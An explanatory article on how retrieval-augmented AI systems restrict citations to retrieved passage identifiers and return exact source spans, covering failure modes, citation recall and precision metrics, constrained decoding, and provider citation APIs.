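# Restricting AI citations to retrieved passage identifiers and returned source spans

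## How a model cites retrieved sources, and how a citation can go wrong

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, following patterns learned in training. When a user asks it for a source, it can produce a plausible title, list of authors and identifier that belong to no real work. Many AI systems therefore search for documents first and give the model what they find. Some let the model cite only those documents, by number or another identifier, and some also show the reader the exact source words behind each citation. These rules can stop a model from citing a source that does not exist, but most of the difficulty lies in ensuring that the cited document supports the sentence that cites it.

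### From a question to a cited answer

Engineers call the basic arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Take an invented structure, the Harrow Bridge, and a user who wants to know when it opened and how busy it is. Software turns the question into a search query, runs the query against a collection of documents and gets back a few short passages. Suppose it gets three:

- [1] The Harrow Bridge opened in March 1932.
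- [2] In 2010 the Harrow Bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day.
- [3] A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of the bridge's hangers, the cables from which the roadway hangs.

The retrieval set is the documents or passages that a system fetches and gives to the model for one answer. The software assigns each passage a number, called the passage identifier, and pastes the numbered passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite. The model generates markers such as "[2]" in the same way as the rest of its answer. The software then turns each marker into a link to the passage with that number.

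The layout of retrieved passages in the prompt has changed little in recent years. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, split Wikipedia and a large web collection into 100-word passages and gave the model the few top-ranked passages, each labelled with a number and a title. They chose short passages partly because a person can check 100 words more easily than the whole web pages that commercial systems such as Bing Chat cited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used five passages of about the same size. They told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation marker, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Some answers still broke the one-marker rule, and Khan and Bhuyan discarded them.

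A citation can also point to a span within a passage, which is a stretch of text with a definite start and end, such as one sentence or a range of characters. The words "in March 1932" form a span of passage [1].

In current chatbots the model itself triggers the search, and models differ widely in how often they do so. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If the model doesn't search, the retrieval set is empty and any source it names comes from its training. A system that allows several searches has to keep a record of everything they returned. For example, *Wayfinder* (2026), a method for teaching an agent which resources to search, pools the documents from all of the agent's searches and discards any citation whose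 identifier doesn't match a document in the pool.

### Three failures

The most obvious failure is a citation to a source that does not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens when nothing restricts the model. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference in full. They looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any index. Across all 26 models the share was 55.4%, ranging from 10.2% to 98.4% for individual models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give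 could not be found.

The prompt in this test required a complete reference, but a suitable real paper may not always have been easy to name, since 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The rate could well be lower in ordinary use.

A citation that meets formal requirements may not refer to a real source. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models for short academic paragraphs with references, and in one condition told them to stay within a given range of publication years. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the range, but the researchers could not confirm most of the references as real. The share they could confirm for Claude Sonnet dropped from 38.1% to 11.9% under this condition.

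A reference that seems not to exist may be a garbled citation of a real work. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, examined 423 hallucinated citations and traced 252 of them to a unique real source. In 185 of those, only the authors' names were wrong. They could not establish a unique source for the other 171 citations. Topaz and colleagues found that even when a reference led to a real paper, its list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. A numbered retrieval set also avoids this kind of error, provided that the model writes only the number and software fills in the bibliographic details from the stored record.

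A citation can also go wrong when the source exists but the system never retrieved it. Suppose the model answers the question about the Harrow Bridge by citing a 1932 newspaper report that it recalls from training. The report may be real and may even contain the date, but its text was not in the model's context when it wrote the answer, so the system has nothing to show a reader who wants to check.

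A model with a search tool can still cite links that were not in its search results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten systems with web search. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of past web pages. The archive has gaps, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a model invented the address, but the models most likely made up some of the addresses rather than taking them from pages they had opened.

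A link checker can remove most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave one to GPT-5.1, the share of its links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the checker will also accept a working page that the model never opened, because it tests whether a page exists and has no access to the search results.

The remaining failure is a misattributed claim, in which the system cites a passage it did retrieve, but the passage does not support the claim. A reader who checks only that the link works will not notice. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that, for eleven leading proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked, but between 39% and 77% of the citations passed a check of the facts against the linked page.

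### Membership and support

Write D for the retrieval set and d for the passage to which a citation points. A restriction on citations enforces one condition:

d ∈ D

that is, the cited passage is a member of the retrieval set. A citation that meets this condition is a valid citation. For a citation to a span, validity means that the span occurs in a document of the set.

Support is a relation between a claim and a passage, S(claim, d). It is full when the passage states or implies everything in the claim, partial when it covers some of the claim, and absent when it covers none. A citation's validity depends only on whether d ∈ D, so software can enforce it without reading the sentence that carries the citation. Enforcing validity does not ensure support, because the same valid citation can be attached to a claim that the passage supports fully, partially, or not at all.

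Consider the answer "It opened in 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day [2]". The citation is valid because passage [2] is in the retrieval set, but the passage only partly supports the sentence. Passage [2] does not mention the opening; that date is in passage [1], which the answer does not cite. The traffic figure does come from passage [2], but the passage dates it to 2010 and the answer presents it as current. Adding [1] to the citation would support the date but not the word "now". The passages would fully support "It opened in 1932 [1] and carried about 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010 [2]".

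| Claim | Cited source | In the retrieval set? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2010 the bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day. | [2] | Yes | Full |
| It opened in 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day. | [2] | Yes | Partial |
| None of its hangers has rusted. | [2] | Yes | None |
| It opened in March 1932. | A newspaper report that the search never returned | No | Full |

In the last row, a restriction blocks the newspaper report even though the report supports the claim, so the rule can keep good sources from readers as well as false ones.

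Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, likewise list membership and support as separate conditions for a sound citation, and add that the passage must have influenced what the model wrote. A sentence can have full support and still be false, for example if it repeats a wrong year from passage [1].

Retrieval makes a citation more likely to support its claim, because a search engine picks passages for their relevance to the question. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of claims about magnetic materials in the scientific literature, compared a model working from memory with the same task after a single search. Where the cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of 122 citations from memory (17%) and 65 of 1,274 citations after a search (5%). This large improvement comes from the search giving the model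 better material, and it doesn't measure what a rule on identifiers would add. All 65 contradicted citations after a search pointed to real papers, so checking that the papers existed would not have caught them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support over a whole answer with two numbers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both for human graders. The first, citation recall, is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Every statement about the outside world counts, including obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". The grader adds "According to" and the cited pages before the statement, then judges whether a reasonable person would agree with the result. For example, "According to [2], the bridge opened in 1932" fails because [2] doesn't fully support the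 claim.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that fully supports its statement counts. A citation that partially supports its statement counts only if the statement's citations together support it fully and none does so alone. In the repaired sentence about the Harrow Bridge, [1] supports one half and [2] supports the other, so both count.

An answer can score well on recall or precision and badly on the other. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision, while an answer with one well-chosen citation and ten uncited sentences would have perfect precision but poor recall. Neither score measures whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying out the top search result and citing it earns nearly perfect scores on both.

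Gao and colleagues replaced the human grader with an entailment check, a trained classifier that tests whether a passage implies a claim. They measure recall on the same principle as Liu and colleagues. For precision, they count a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations still support the statement without it. This rule usually gives the same result as that of Liu and colleagues, but not always. Suppose a fourth passage repeated the opening date and the repaired sentence cited [1], [2] and [4]. Liu and colleagues would count all three citations, but Gao and colleagues would count only [2], because [1] and [4] both give the date and either could be removed if the other remained. Precision figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

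The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations for search technology, uses weighted versions that give credit for partial support. As Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, set them out, full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept the same weights for the following round. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. Take this answer:

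"The bridge opened in 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day [2]. A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of its hangers [3]. The bridge is safe for heavy lorries."

The opening sentence has partial support and scores 0.5. The sentence about rust has full support and scores 1. The sentence about lorries has no citation, which TREC treats as no support, so it scores 0.

Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

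Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

Both citations in this answer are valid, so counting valid citations would give it a perfect score. The answer scores lower under Liu and colleagues' stricter definitions than under TREC's, with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, because only the sentence about rust has full support.

To save labor, TREC's graders judged only the first passage that each sentence cited. The repaired sentence, "It opened in 1932 [1] and carried about 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010 [2]", would therefore earn 0.5 for passage [1], the same score the faulty original earns for passage [2]. If it were split into two sentences, each with its own citation, both would earn full marks.

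## Limiting the model to identifiers from its retrieval set

A system can enforce the condition d ∈ D at four points. It can instruct the model in the prompt to cite only the passages it received, check the finished answer with a filter, list the allowed values for a citation field in a schema, or use a grammar to block identifiers outside D while the model writes.

### Asking in the prompt

Telling the model to cite only the identifiers it was given takes little effort and works with any model, but it only makes an invented identifier less likely. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The prompt specified the citation format and told the model to cite only the filenames it had received and not to invent sources. The model still wrote some citations with doubled or mismatched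 brackets, and the competition's scoring software would have ignored those citations.

Other text in the prompt can override the instruction. Blaise Albis-Burdige, who released the open-source Python library citeformer in April 2026, gave a model six sources and told it to cite [7] and [8]. With unrestricted output, the fabrication rate was 100%, according to citeformer's *Guarantees* page. The prompt was adversarial, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models invent numbers in ordinary use. But a similar error could happen by accident, because passages from scientific papers often contain their own reference numbers, and a model may copy one into its answer.

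Even when the model follows the instruction to cite only retrieved identifiers, it can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. *How to get a RAG application to add citations*, a guide to LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, includes an example that relies on the prompt alone. The model gives a cheetah's speed as 93 to 104 km/h and cites two retrieved articles by valid identifiers, with a quotation from each. One quotation contains the speed, but the other, "The fastest land animal is the cheetah", does not.

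### Checking the markers afterwards

Once the answer is finished, a filter extracts the numbers from each citation marker and compares them with the number of retrieved passages. Vaquill's *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, an engineering post from a software company, gives code for this. The code expands a range such as "1-3" into separate numbers, removes any number outside the retrieval set and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose the model cited "[2,7]" in a sentence about the Harrow Bridge. Since 7 is outside the set, the filter would shorten the marker to "[2]". It would delete a marker that contained only "[7]" but keep the sentence.

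After filtering, every marker that the code recognizes points to a real passage, but markers in an unusual format can remain because the code can't parse them. Deleting a marker can also mislead the reader. If a sentence cited both [2] and an invented source, it now seems to rest on [2] alone, although passage [2] may cover only part of it. A developer can reduce this problem by logging each deletion or asking the model to rewrite the sentence, since the raw answer still contains the invalid marker. If the model writes [3] instead of [2], however, the code can't detect the error because both numbers are in range.

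Some systems repair citations as well as deleting them, and repair can raise an answer's scores without improving support. Truong and Tian built their system for the CheckThat! 2026 competition. Each competing system had to write a full article from a claim, the verdict of professional fact-checkers and a set of source documents. The organizers scored citation precision, citation recall, coverage of the supplied evidence, and agreement with the fact-checkers' own text. After the model finished writing, Truong and Tian's software corrected the brackets and replaced filenames with web addresses. If a filename appeared in the article without a proper citation, the software added the citation as a separate sentence at the end.

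The software also cited documents the model had never received. An earlier step set aside any document that was nearly empty or had little similarity to the claim, but the finished article listed these documents as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". These citations are invalid, but the scoring software accepted any document from the supplied set.

| Measure | Truong and Tian | Official baseline |
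|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 0.902 | 0.329 |
| Citation precision | 0.240 | 0.223 |
| Citation recall | 0.276 | 0.240 |
| Agreement with the professionals' article | 0.295 | 0.298 |
| Mean | 0.428 | 0.272 |

The entry ranked third of nine, and coverage accounts for about nine-tenths of its lead over the baseline, which used the larger GPT-5-mini. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they designed the repairs to improve the automatic scores and that the repairs don't check whether the evidence supports the sentence. They did not run the system without the repairs, so the size of the repairs' effect is unknown. Another part of the system gave the model at least one sentence from every relevant document, which would also have raised coverage.

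### Listing the allowed identifiers in a schema

Many providers let a developer request the answer in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and supply a schema that defines what each field may contain. A schema does not automatically restrict citations to the retrieval set. The schema in LangChain's guide has a text field for the answer and a list of whole numbers for the sources, so it accepts 7 even if no retrieved passage has that identifier.

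To limit the model to retrieved identifiers, the developer can list them in the schema as an enumerated list (enum). For the Harrow Bridge, the enum would be 1, 2 and 3. OpenAI promises in *Structured Outputs* that the model will not produce a value outside the list. An OpenAI schema may contain up to 1,000 enum values, which could limit an agent that pools the results of many searches. OpenAI's schemas also accept a minimum and a maximum, so a developer could write "from 1 to 3" instead. Anthropic's schemas, described in *Structured outputs*, do not accept numerical limits, so the developer has to list the numbers.

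Enforcing an identifier's format restricts the model less than allowing only identifiers from the retrieved list. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested three tools for constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a set rule. Two models with about 70 billion parameters each answered questions about Turkish legal documents, whose identifiers look like "344.0321.DOR.2021_1630505603_page_623". Between 0.06% and 3.20% of references were false positives, meaning that the identifier did not match the expected ones from the retrieved context. Blocking every identifier outside the retrieved list should leave no invented ones, so the tools probably enforced only the format. Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt lowered the rate for Llama-3.3-70B from about 3% to at most 0.53%.

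Both providers warn that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. Software can detect these cases from a flag in the response. Anthropic adds that a text value may come back with different capitalization and no warning, so one identifier could be mistaken for another that differs only in its capital letters. Using plain numbers as identifiers avoids this problem.

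A schema can restrict the citation field to 1, 2 and 3, but if the answer field is free text, the model can write "according to source 7" there without violating the schema. If the sources are in a separate list for the whole answer, the reader also can't tell which sentence each source is meant to support. A schema can fix this by giving each sentence its own citation field.

### Blocking tokens with a grammar

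A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of characters the model may produce. citeformer builds one for each request. With three passages, its rule for a citation marker is:

cite-id ::= "[" ("1" | "2" | "3") "]"

The vertical bars mean "or". Any other number between the brackets breaks the rule.

At each step, the model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

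p'(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed

p'(t) = 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The system then chooses the next token from p' instead of p.

Suppose the model has written "The Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 1998", which none of the three passages mentions, and is about to add a citation. Suppose also that each marker is a single token and that the model gives most of its probability to [7], which doesn't exist. The probabilities of the allowed markers total Z = 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40.

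| Marker | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| [1] | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| [2] | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| [3] | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 |
| [7] | 0.60 | 0 |

If the system samples from these probabilities, it will cite [2] five times in eight, and if it always takes the most probable token, it will cite [2] every time. Blocking [7] doesn't change the proportions among the allowed markers, so [2] is 2.5 times as likely as [1] both before and after. It also adds no information about which passage supports the sentence.

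A citation marker usually takes several tokens, and the software recalculates which tokens are allowed at each step. With twelve passages, for example, it would allow only "0", "1", "2" or a closing bracket after "[1".

Large providers now enforce schemas in much the same way. Anthropic compiles the schema into a grammar and samples only tokens the grammar allows, and citeformer's *Architecture* page also describes token-level blocking at OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The main practical difference is that the blocking runs on the provider's systems, so customers have to trust the provider, whereas someone who runs an open model can inspect the software that does it.

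### From an invented source to an arbitrary one

In the example, the grammar blocks [7], which doesn't exist, and the model instead cites [2], a real passage about traffic in 2010 that doesn't mention a closure. The link works, so a reader has to read the passage to discover the misattribution. A reader who clicked on [7] would have found nothing and might have become suspicious. A filter would have removed [7] and left the sentence without a citation.

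The replacement may be correct. For example, the model may have based a sentence on passage [2] and then copied a stray "[7]" from that passage's text. With [7] blocked, [2] may well be the most probable identifier left, in which case blocking corrects the citation. How often blocking helps or harms therefore depends on why the model would have cited the invalid number.

No published experiment appears to have measured this conversion, so the claim that it happens is an inference from the algorithm. To measure it, a researcher could collect invented markers from unrestricted answers, turn on the grammar at the same points and grade the passages that replace them. citeformer's tests cover only the identifiers. In the test with six sources, the grammar reduced the fabrication rate from 100% to 0%. Another 40 runs, across four kinds of prompt, two models and five random seeds, also produced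 no invented markers. A correct implementation would always give this result, so these tests check the software for bugs and don't show whether the citations were good.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that constrained decoding can produce correctly formatted output with the wrong content. The paper measures how far each blocking step changes the model's probabilities as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed options before blocking. When Z is 1, the model would have obeyed the rule anyway, so the change is zero. In the Harrow Bridge example, the change is log(1/0.40), or about 0.92 using natural logarithms. If the model had given the three real passages a combined probability of only 1%, the change would be about 4.6.

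A citation system could record Z whenever the model writes a citation marker and flag citations where Z is low. Reddy and colleagues use the sum of log Z over a whole output to choose between alternative versions, but they didn't test citations. A high Z would not show that the cited passage supports the claim, since a model can confidently cite the wrong real passage.

### What the grammar leaves open

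citeformer's documentation lists several things that the library does not enforce. It doesn't check that the source itself is correct. It doesn't improve the search, so if the retrieved passages are irrelevant and every sentence needs a citation, the model has to cite them anyway. The developer must also decide whether the chosen citation policy suits the task. The library can run an entailment check on the finished text, but that check plays no part in the blocking.

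A model can also name a source in ordinary prose. In the strictest grammar, which citeformer's *ADR-007* (2026), a design note, sets out in full, the text before a marker may contain any character except an opening square bracket, a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark. The following sentence would pass:

"The Harrow Gazette reported in 1932 that the bridge had opened in March [1]."

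The marker is valid, and passage [1] gives the month. But the newspaper may not exist, and a reader could easily mistake [1] for a link to its report. The model could also write "(source 7)" in round brackets. A grammar cannot easily prevent this, because the names of sources are ordinary text. Blocking those names would also stop the model from mentioning a newspaper that a retrieved passage discusses.

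The citeformer software writes the reference list from stored records, so a made-up title can appear in the prose but not in the list.

### Requiring a citation or allowing none

The rule about identifiers determines which passages the model may cite. A separate rule determines where it must cite one. citeformer offers three policies:

- REQUIRED: every sentence must end with at least one citation.
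- QUOTES_ONLY: only text in quotation marks needs a citation.
- AUTO: the model may cite anywhere and may also cite nothing.

AUTO blocks invented markers but lets the model write sentences without a marker, so an answer with no citations satisfies it. REQUIRED also blocks uncited sentences. If the user asks whether the Harrow Bridge is safe and the model would otherwise reply "I can't tell from the passages", under REQUIRED it cannot finish that sentence without citing one of the three passages. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the probability the model gave to citing nothing also goes to tokens that the grammar allows.

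Under REQUIRED, every sentence has a citation, so uncited sentences can't lower citation recall. But the model may add some citations only because the grammar requires them, which can lower precision. AUTO risks lower recall instead, because it can leave sentences uncited. A schema offers a similar choice. In Anthropic's schemas, a developer can set the minimum length of each sentence's list of sources to 0, which makes citations optional, or to 1, which makes them compulsory.

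The first version of REQUIRED, which was meant to make citations compulsory, stopped the model from ending a sentence without a citation but did not limit the sentence's length. Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, a very small model, generated text until it reached its 200-token limit, without producing a single citation marker or breaking the grammar.

citeformer's *ADR-009* (2026) describes the fix. After 240 characters without a sentence ending, the grammar allows only an opening bracket, so the model has to cite something. Most sentences fit within this limit, as about 95% of those in the project's benchmark had fewer than 180 characters. A longer sentence breaks off in the middle of a clause, with a citation at the break, and a developer who expects long sentences has to raise the limit. Because a full stop can only end a sentence in this grammar, the model also cannot write a decimal such as 3.5.

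The developer of verifiable-rag, another open-source library, compared requested with compulsory citations in *Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE*. ALCE is the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for their 2023 study. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same questions in two ways. In one, the prompt asked for one citation per sentence. In the other, a schema required between one and three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results:

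| Question set | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | Prompt | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| ASQA | Schema | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | Prompt | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| QAMPARI | Schema | 95.2% | 90.6% |

Recall rose by 5 to 7 points and precision barely changed. But the schema allowed up to three citations where the prompt asked for one, and each extra citation is another chance for a sentence to be supported. The result is therefore evidence about requiring more citations, and provides little evidence about restricting identifiers. The finding on precision also depends on the grader. When Haiku 4.5 graded the same ASQA answers, precision fell from 93.4% with the prompt to 89.3% with the schema.

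### The cost of constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can take extra time, mostly at the start. Anthropic has to compile each new schema before its first use, and keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after the last use. A system that always retrieves three passages can number them and use the same enum for every question, whereas a system that cites documents by name needs a new schema for each retrieval set. Uğur and colleagues found that their three tools took almost the same time, about 30 seconds per answer with Llama-3.3-70B and 51 with Qwen2.5-72B. They did not time the models without constraints, so their figures don't show how much time the constraints add.

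The effect on quality can be much larger. Reddy and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to six open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model solved 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described a JSON format, and 47.6% when software enforced that format. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

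They attribute the loss to low values of Z. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, a model would begin with a word such as "Ok", but the format requires an opening brace, to which the model assigns a very low probability. The software forces the model to continue from that brace. In this example, the constrained model answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct x = 14.

Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding addresses this problem in two steps. The model first writes a draft without restrictions, then writes the final output under the constraint with the draft in its context. Because the draft already contains the answer, the tokens that the format requires become more probable, so blocking other tokens changes the output less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model's score rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The average over six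 models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

Part of this gain may simply come from letting the model work through the problem in a draft, which a format with a single answer field doesn't allow. Some current systems already give the model room to do this. For example, Anthropic's grammars apply only to the final output, so a model can reason without restriction before answering.

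These losses are probably larger than those a citation grammar would cause. JSON restricts tokens throughout the output, while a grammar with optional citations restricts them only inside the markers. REQUIRED restricts tokens more often, because it also controls how each sentence ends. Reddy and colleagues tested neither kind of citation grammar, and they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

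A draft also might not prevent invented citations from becoming arbitrary ones. If the draft cites [7] and no retrieved passage has that identifier, the model will probably still assign [7] the highest probability in the second step, and the grammar will replace it with the identifier of a real passage.

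## Returning or forcing the exact words of the source

A passage number directs the reader to a passage but not to specific words in it. A developer can ask the model to add a quotation, but the model can change the words. For example, it might write that according to [2], "the Harrow Bridge carries about 160,000 vehicles a day", even though passage [2] uses the past tense and dates the figure to 2010.

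Software can prevent misquotation by copying the words from the document, so the model only has to identify the passage. Alternatively, the model can write the quotation while software blocks any token that departs from the source.

### Pointing to the words

Copying quotations with software is sometimes called deterministic quoting. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, credits the name to Matt Yeung, who described the pattern in April 2024. Developers who wanted it had to write their own elaborate prompts and code. In January 2025 Anthropic added a citation feature to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models, so developers no longer have to do most of this work themselves.

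The steps below follow Anthropic's developer documentation, *Citations*. Suppose a developer joins the three Harrow Bridge passages into one plain-text document, turns citations on, and asks when the bridge opened and how busy it is. Anthropic's software first splits the document into sentences, a step called chunking. In a plain-text document, the model can cite a single sentence or several consecutive ones, but not part of a sentence.

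| Sentence | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in March 1932. | 0 | 40 |
| In 2010 the Harrow Bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day. | 40 | 104 |
| A 2015 survey found rust on 40 of the bridge's hangers, the cables from which the roadway hangs. | 104 | 200 |

Character positions start at 0, and the end position is the one just after the span. The opening sentence and the space after it therefore run from 0 to 39.

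The model receives the sentences together with the question. When a claim draws on one of them, the model writes a pointer in a fixed format. The documentation does not show the format, but a pointer to the traffic figure must amount to "document 0, second sentence". Software then parses the pointer, finds the sentence and copies its text into the response. The model never generates the quoted words, and the customer doesn't pay for them as output.

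The response arrives as a series of text blocks, each of which can carry its own list of citations. If the model gave the faulty answer "It opened in March 1932 and now carries 160,000 vehicles a day", the block for the traffic figure would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "now carries 160,000 vehicles a day",
  "citations": [
    {
      "type": "char_location",
      "cited_text": "In 2010 the Harrow Bridge carried about 160,000 vehicles a day. ",
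      "document_index": 0,
      "document_title": "Harrow Bridge",
      "start_char_index": 40,
      "end_char_index": 104
    }
  ]
}
```

The "text" field contains the model's own wording, and the "cited_text" field contains the returned span, which software has copied from the document. A developer can also use the two character positions to highlight the sentence in the original.

The type of position depends on the type of document. For a PDF, the record gives page numbers and excludes the end page, so a start of 5 and an end of 6 mean page 5 alone. The cited text is still one or more sentences from that page. A developer can also divide a document into blocks by hand, which suits lists and transcripts. The record then gives block numbers.

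The developer's choice of blocks determines how much text a citation returns. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples, uses the help pages of an invented pet shop. The response returns single sentences when the developer supplies the pages as plain text, and an entire page when the developer supplies each page as one block. Both spans are exact, but the reader has to search the longer one for the relevant words.

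The returned text exactly matches the text that the software extracted, which can differ from the original document. In a worked example with a PDF research paper, "self-improvement" comes back as "selfimprovement", apparently because the hyphen fell at the end of a line. Images and scanned PDFs with no extractable text cannot be cited. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude's own web search returned spans of at most 150 characters, so a long sentence could lose a qualification at its end.

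A developer can also give the model a title and background notes for each document, which the model can read but not cite. If the date of the traffic count appeared only in the notes, the model could still write "in 2010", but the returned span would not contain the year.

### What the pointer guarantees

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that "citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Its worked examples also rule out citations to any document or location the developer did not supply. Since the software derives the quoted text from the pointer, a valid pointer always yields words from the document.

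Anthropic doesn't guarantee that a claim will have a citation, or that a response will include every value a developer asks for. For extracting named values from a document, its documentation recommends asking for one line per value, then checking that every value is present and has at least one citation. If the prompt asks for only JSON, the response may contain few or no citations.

A schema could make citations compulsory, but in May 2026 Anthropic returned an error for requests that combined a schema with its built-in citation feature. The feature inserts citations between pieces of text, while a schema requires the whole output to be JSON. A developer who needs both could instead number the sentences of each document, list the numbers as the allowed values in a schema, and write code that returns the exact source sentence for each cited number.

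Anthropic and one of its customers reported better citations when the feature launched, but their figures don't show whether the cited passages supported the claims. Anthropic (2025) wrote that in internal tests the feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most systems that developers had built themselves. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That rate would be 0% if every pointer were valid, even if many of the cited sentences had nothing to do with the claims.

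### What other providers return

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, also returns text with its citations, but the text is the whole document the developer supplied. Cohere's *RAG Citations* explains that each citation contains a start and end position, the words between them, and the sources. The positions refer to the answer, not the source. For the Harrow Bridge, a citation could mark the words "160,000 vehicles a day" in the answer and attach the full text of passage [2].

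With a one-sentence passage, this is as precise as Anthropic's record. But Cohere's *Documents and Citations* recommends supplying documents of up to 300 words, and a reader would have to search the whole document for the relevant sentence. If the model cannot use any of the documents, its response has no citations.

Developers can choose between two citation modes when streaming an answer. In accurate mode, the default, the model writes the whole answer and then adds citations to specific parts of it. In fast mode, it adds citations as it writes, so the reader sees them sooner, but Cohere warns that they are slightly less relevant. The sample code under the heading for accurate mode mistakenly selects fast mode.

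A model can choose its sources before writing an answer even if it adds the citations afterwards. By default, an earlier Cohere model, Command R 08-2024, predicted which documents were relevant, then which of them it would cite, then wrote the answer, and finally inserted the citations (Cohere, 2024). The current documentation describes only the last two steps, so it is unclear whether newer models still select their sources first.

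OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends a citation marker to developers but does not guarantee the citations. The marker resembles those in the training data of OpenAI's models. It contains a source identifier and, if the developer wants it, a range of line numbers. If the three Harrow Bridge sentences were lines L1 to L3 of a file, the model would cite the traffic figure with the file's identifier and "L2". The developer's software could then copy line 2 from the file and show it to the reader as a returned span.

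The prompt tells the model never to invent an identifier or a line range, but nothing prevents it. OpenAI's sample code for reading the markers checks only their form. It would accept a citation of line L20 even though the file has only three lines, so the developer has to add a check that the line exists. OpenAI also warns that line ranges are harder for the model than larger units, and recommends citing blocks of text in most systems.

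According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a citation from the company's built-in search tool gives the address and title of a web page and the citation's position in the answer, but no text from the page. The developer can separately request a list of every address the model consulted and compare the cited addresses with it. This comparison shows whether the model consulted a cited page, but not whether the page supports the claim.

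A citation from OpenAI's file search tool gives the file's identifier, its name and a number. The OpenAI reference defines the number as the place in the answer where the citation belongs, not a position in the file. In the sample response in OpenAI's documentation, four citations at two points in the answer all name the same PDF, with no page or passage to tell them apart.

One of Google's interfaces, described in *GroundingMetadata* and meant for its cloud customers, links each segment of the answer to one or more retrieved chunks. For a web page, the chunk consists of an address, a title and a domain. For a document from the customer's own collection, it can also include the retrieved text, but the record doesn't mark which words in that text support the claim.

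The same record has a field for a score from 0 to 1 that indicates confidence that the source supports the claim. The field is filled in for Gemini 2.0 and earlier models but empty for Gemini 2.5 and later. A developer who relied on the score to flag weak citations now needs another check.

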